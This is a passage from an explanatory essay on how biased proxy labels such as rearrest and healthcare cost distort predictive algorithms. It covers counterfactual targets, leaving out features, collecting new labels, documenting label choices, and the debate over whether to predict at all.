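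These ranges can become too wide to use. COMPAS had a 69% chance of ranking a randomly chosen white defendant who was rearrested above one who was not. If 12% of white defendants reoffended without being rearrested, its chance of ranking a reoffender above a non-reoffender could be anywhere from 51% to 84%. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) reproduces these limits with a more general method. Further assumptions narrow the range, but the paper warns that unrealistic ones can give a false sense of security.

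### Predicting what would happen under another decision

A decision-maker needs to know what would happen under each available choice, but even a perfectly accurate label records only what happened after the choice that was made. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, illustrates this with a 1995 project to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital.

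The computer scientist Rich Caruana trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it ranked patients well. A second program learned readable rules from the same data, including one that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they treated these patients more intensively, often sending them straight to intensive care, and more of them survived as a result. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of the patients who most needed treatment.

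The death records were accurate, and more data from the same hospital would have shown the same pattern. Tal calls the problem target specification bias. In his account, the doctors wanted to know each patient's risk if everyone received the same care. "The same care" still needs a definition, and for an admission decision the most useful definition is probably the care a patient would get at home.

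The right target depends on the action being considered. A hospital choosing patients for a care programme needs to predict how they would do without it. A judge considering release needs to predict how defendants would behave if released. Estimating the benefit of an action, such as sending bail reminders, requires predicting outcomes both with and without it.

Decisions about people can also change how often a label is wrong. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan and colleagues reanalysed the health cost data, treating high cost as a yes-or-no sign of medical need. Among patients outside the care programme, this label was wrong for 37% of those who did not need care and 39% of those who did. Among enrolled patients, the rates were 64% and 13%, so a single correction applied to both groups would be wrong for each. Closer supervision may have raised spending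 on enrolled patients who were not very ill.

Their method handles both problems together. To predict what happens without the programme, the developer trains only on people who were not in it and uses the error rates for that group. Within the group, the developer gives more weight to people who were unlikely to be left out of the programme. For example, if patients of a certain kind had a 20% chance of being left out, each patient left out counts five times, to represent that patient and four similar patients who enrolled.

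Reweighting works only if the data include everything that affected both the decision and the outcome, and if every kind of person had some chance of each decision. If doctors had admitted every pneumonia patient with asthma, no reweighting could show how such patients would fare at home. Comparing lenient and strict judges can relax the first requirement, because chance partly determines who gets which decision.

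The researchers tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true outcomes. With 60,000 cases and the correct error rates, its predictions were right 73% to 75% of the time, close to the 77% for a model trained on the true outcomes. When the program had to estimate the error rates itself, accuracy fell to between 65% and 69%. In two of the five settings, a model that allowed for the decision but left the labels uncorrected did better, so correcting labels with poorly estimated error rates can be worse than leaving them uncorrected.

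### When leaving out a feature helps

A developer who cannot correct the label may still be able to limit the harm by leaving out certain features. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* proves when this improves predictions of the intended outcome. Let X be the features that the model already uses, Z an extra feature, Y the intended outcome and Y' the proxy. The theorem compares two models of Y', one with Z and one without, by their average squared error in predicting Y:

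error with Z − error without Z = G − 2C.

G is the amount by which Z reduces the unexplained variation in Y', and it can't be negative. C is the average covariance between Y and the predictions made with Z, among people who have the same X. It is positive if the two tend to rise and fall together. If C is zero or negative, adding a Z that changes the predictions makes them worse for Y, however much it improves them for Y'.

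The model with neighbourhood predicts 10% in North and 5% in South, and the model without it predicts 7.5% for everyone. Adding neighbourhood therefore moves each prediction by 2.5 percentage points, so G is 0.025², or 0.000625. Reoffending does not vary between the neighbourhoods, so C is 0 and adding neighbourhood raises the squared error by 0.000625.

By the same formula, adding neighbourhood would improve the predictions if the recorded rates stayed the same but people in North truly reoffended more, by over 2.5 points, half the recorded gap of 5 points. To decide whether to keep the feature, the developer therefore doesn't need the exact reoffending rates, only whether the true gap is more than half the recorded one.

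The case for leaving neighbourhood out is stronger when the model also uses past arrests. Someone with two arrests has probably committed about four offences if they live in North, where police detect half of offences, and about eight if they live in South. The person from North may therefore be less likely to reoffend, but is more likely to be arrested again if they do, so a model of rearrest that includes neighbourhood can raise their score when it should lower it. The paper's rule is that developers should leave out a feature that, among people who are otherwise alike, is related to the proxy in one direction and to the intended outcome in the other. This rule applies when the model's prediction changes in a straight line with the feature.

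If the proxy differs from the intended outcome only by random noise unrelated to the features, the usual advice holds and more information helps.

The first case study used 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and past arrests, while the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. The data did not record reoffending, so the researchers simulated it under different assumptions. The simpler model predicted reoffending better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and arrest history, while the fuller model did better when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Choosing between the models therefore required an assumption about reoffending that the arrest data could not test.

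The second case study used the artificial version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues released to protect patients' privacy. It compared two models that predicted cost. One used 150 features, including past spending, race, sex and age, and the other used only 128 measures of current health. At every programme size the researchers examined, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic conditions the next year, and more Black patients. A hospital that had only cost as a label could therefore have got some of the benefit of a better label by giving the model less information.

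Omitting neighbourhood as a feature conflicts with correcting for error rates, because the correction depends on where people live to apply the right detection rate. If the developer has good estimates of those rates, it is better to keep the feature and correct the label, which also preserves any true difference between the neighbourhoods. Omitting the feature makes more sense when the rates are unknown and the developer has good reason to think the true difference is small.

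### Collecting new labels and combining old ones

Better data on the intended outcome would make many of these assumptions unnecessary. Retraining on illness was possible in the cost study because the hospital already had the records. Elsewhere the developer may have to pay for such data. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* suggests collecting the true outcome for a small group when a full dataset would cost too much. The group may be too small to train a model but large enough to show which features or labels to use.

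Suppose researchers learned whether each of 400 randomly chosen people released in South had reoffended. If 20% had, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way, so the court could estimate the detection rate at between 21% and 31% and rule out the 50% that applies in North. Random selection matters because following up only the people whom police already suspect would reproduce the fault in the arrest records. Interviewing rejected applicants, as under the exploring model, also produces new labels, but these will be biased if the interviewers are biased.

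New labels are seldom perfect. Released people may not admit to a crime, even in a confidential interview. A second flawed record can still help if its errors have different causes. Suppose researchers interview all 1,000 people released in South. Of the 200 who reoffended, police arrested 50 and 80 admit to an offence. If an arrest makes no difference to whether someone admits it, about 20 people will appear in both records, and

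total reoffenders = 50 × 80 ÷ 20 = 200.

Biologists use the same arithmetic to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. The method doesn't require knowing the detection rate in advance. But the estimate will be too low if people who have been arrested are more willing to admit an offence because the police already know about it. If 32 people appear in both records, for example, the estimate falls to 125. Using convictions as the second record would be worse. If all 30 people convicted were among the 50 arrested, the calculation would give 50 × 30 ÷ 30 = 50, which would imply that police had missed nobody.

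More elaborate methods, such as latent class analysis, combine several records and allow for false positives. Guerdan and colleagues note in *Ground(less) Truth* that latent class analysis also assumes the records' errors are independent given the true outcome. De-Arteaga and colleagues instead use experts' decisions as the label where experts consistently agree, and the recorded outcome elsewhere. This may help when the experts know something the record misses, but it would be a poor choice for hiring if recruiters agreed because they shared a prejudice.

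Combining existing records is usually cheaper than collecting new ones, but it adds assumptions about how the errors in the existing records are related. A modest new sample can test those assumptions, so doing both will often work best for developers.

### Documenting the choice

Developers often change targets during a project, as Passi and Barocas saw at the car-loan company, and later users may not know that an alternative existed. Coston and colleagues propose a written set of questions to answer before building a model. The questions cover the decision and its goals, how well the label fits those goals, the reasons for using each feature, and the differences between the people in the data and those the model will score. The last part is for weighing these concerns against other considerations, such as efficiency.

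The researchers prefer open questions to a checklist. A checklist to complete before release is based on the assumption that the team will release the model, and it encourages people to brush problems aside. Their questions cover whether an algorithm is appropriate at all. The protocol is only an outline, and the researchers had not yet worked out its detailed questions with the people who would use it.

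The document should also list the rejected labels and the reason for rejecting each. A reviewer could then see whether the team chose a less valid label because a model could predict it more accurately, as did some of the data scientists interviewed for the 2025 paper *Measurement as Bricolage*.

A developer could use newer methods to add numbers to the document. For example, they could compare the candidate labels using AEquity, a 2025 tool for finding biased labels. They could also use the procedure of Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) to add bias to real data and measure how quickly a model's results deteriorate as its labels get worse.

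Developers who use language models to produce labels, for instance by grading interview answers, need to keep further documentation. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* treats such judgements as measurements that need the same tests as any others, including tests of reliability, meaning whether the scores stay stable over time. Racial bias in résumé ratings has changed direction between generations of models, so a developer should record which version produced each label and repeat the tests after an update.

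### Whether to predict at all

Some critics think that choosing better targets would not fix these systems. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines eight prominent algorithms, including COMPAS, that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them. It argues that the same objections apply to all eight: the labels do not match what decision-makers care about, accurate predictions do not necessarily lead to good decisions, social outcomes are hard to predict, and people have little chance to contest the results. The paper concludes that redesign cannot easily remove these faults and that developers should have to show that their tools are not harmful.

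Many economists argue that an algorithm should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide. Recruiters and judges also make predictions, and their reasons are harder to inspect than an algorithm's. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) develop this argument in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*. In their model, a government that cares about equality should still let algorithms learn from all the useful information in the data, and pursue equality through how the predictions are used in decisions. Also in the model, if private firms must disclose their algorithms and data, using algorithms leads to less discrimination than leaving every decision to people.

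The advice to use all the data seems to contradict the theorem about leaving features out. They are consistent if the government knows how the proxy differs from the intended outcome, because it can then use neighbourhood to correct the scores. A developer who trains a model on rearrest and interprets its predictions as reoffending does not know this difference. Disclosure would show a regulator that the label was rearrest, but not how many offences the police had missed.

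The bail studies give strong evidence that people often predict badly, but such studies usually score both the algorithm and the judge on a recorded outcome. If that outcome is biased, the algorithm has an unfair advantage, because it was trained to predict the record and the judge may have been trying to do something else.

The economists are right that an algorithm's faults are not enough to reject it, because human decisions may be worse. To show that human decisions are worse, a developer needs an outcome that measures the decision's real purpose and does not come from the people being compared with the algorithm. Cowgill's experiment came close by measuring engineers' later work as well as their interview results. Without such an outcome, nobody can show that the algorithm makes better decisions, and Wang and colleagues have a good case for requiring the developer to find one before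 anyone uses the algorithm.

Sometimes neither an algorithm nor a person needs to predict anything. For example, a court can send reminders to every defendant without predicting who will forget.
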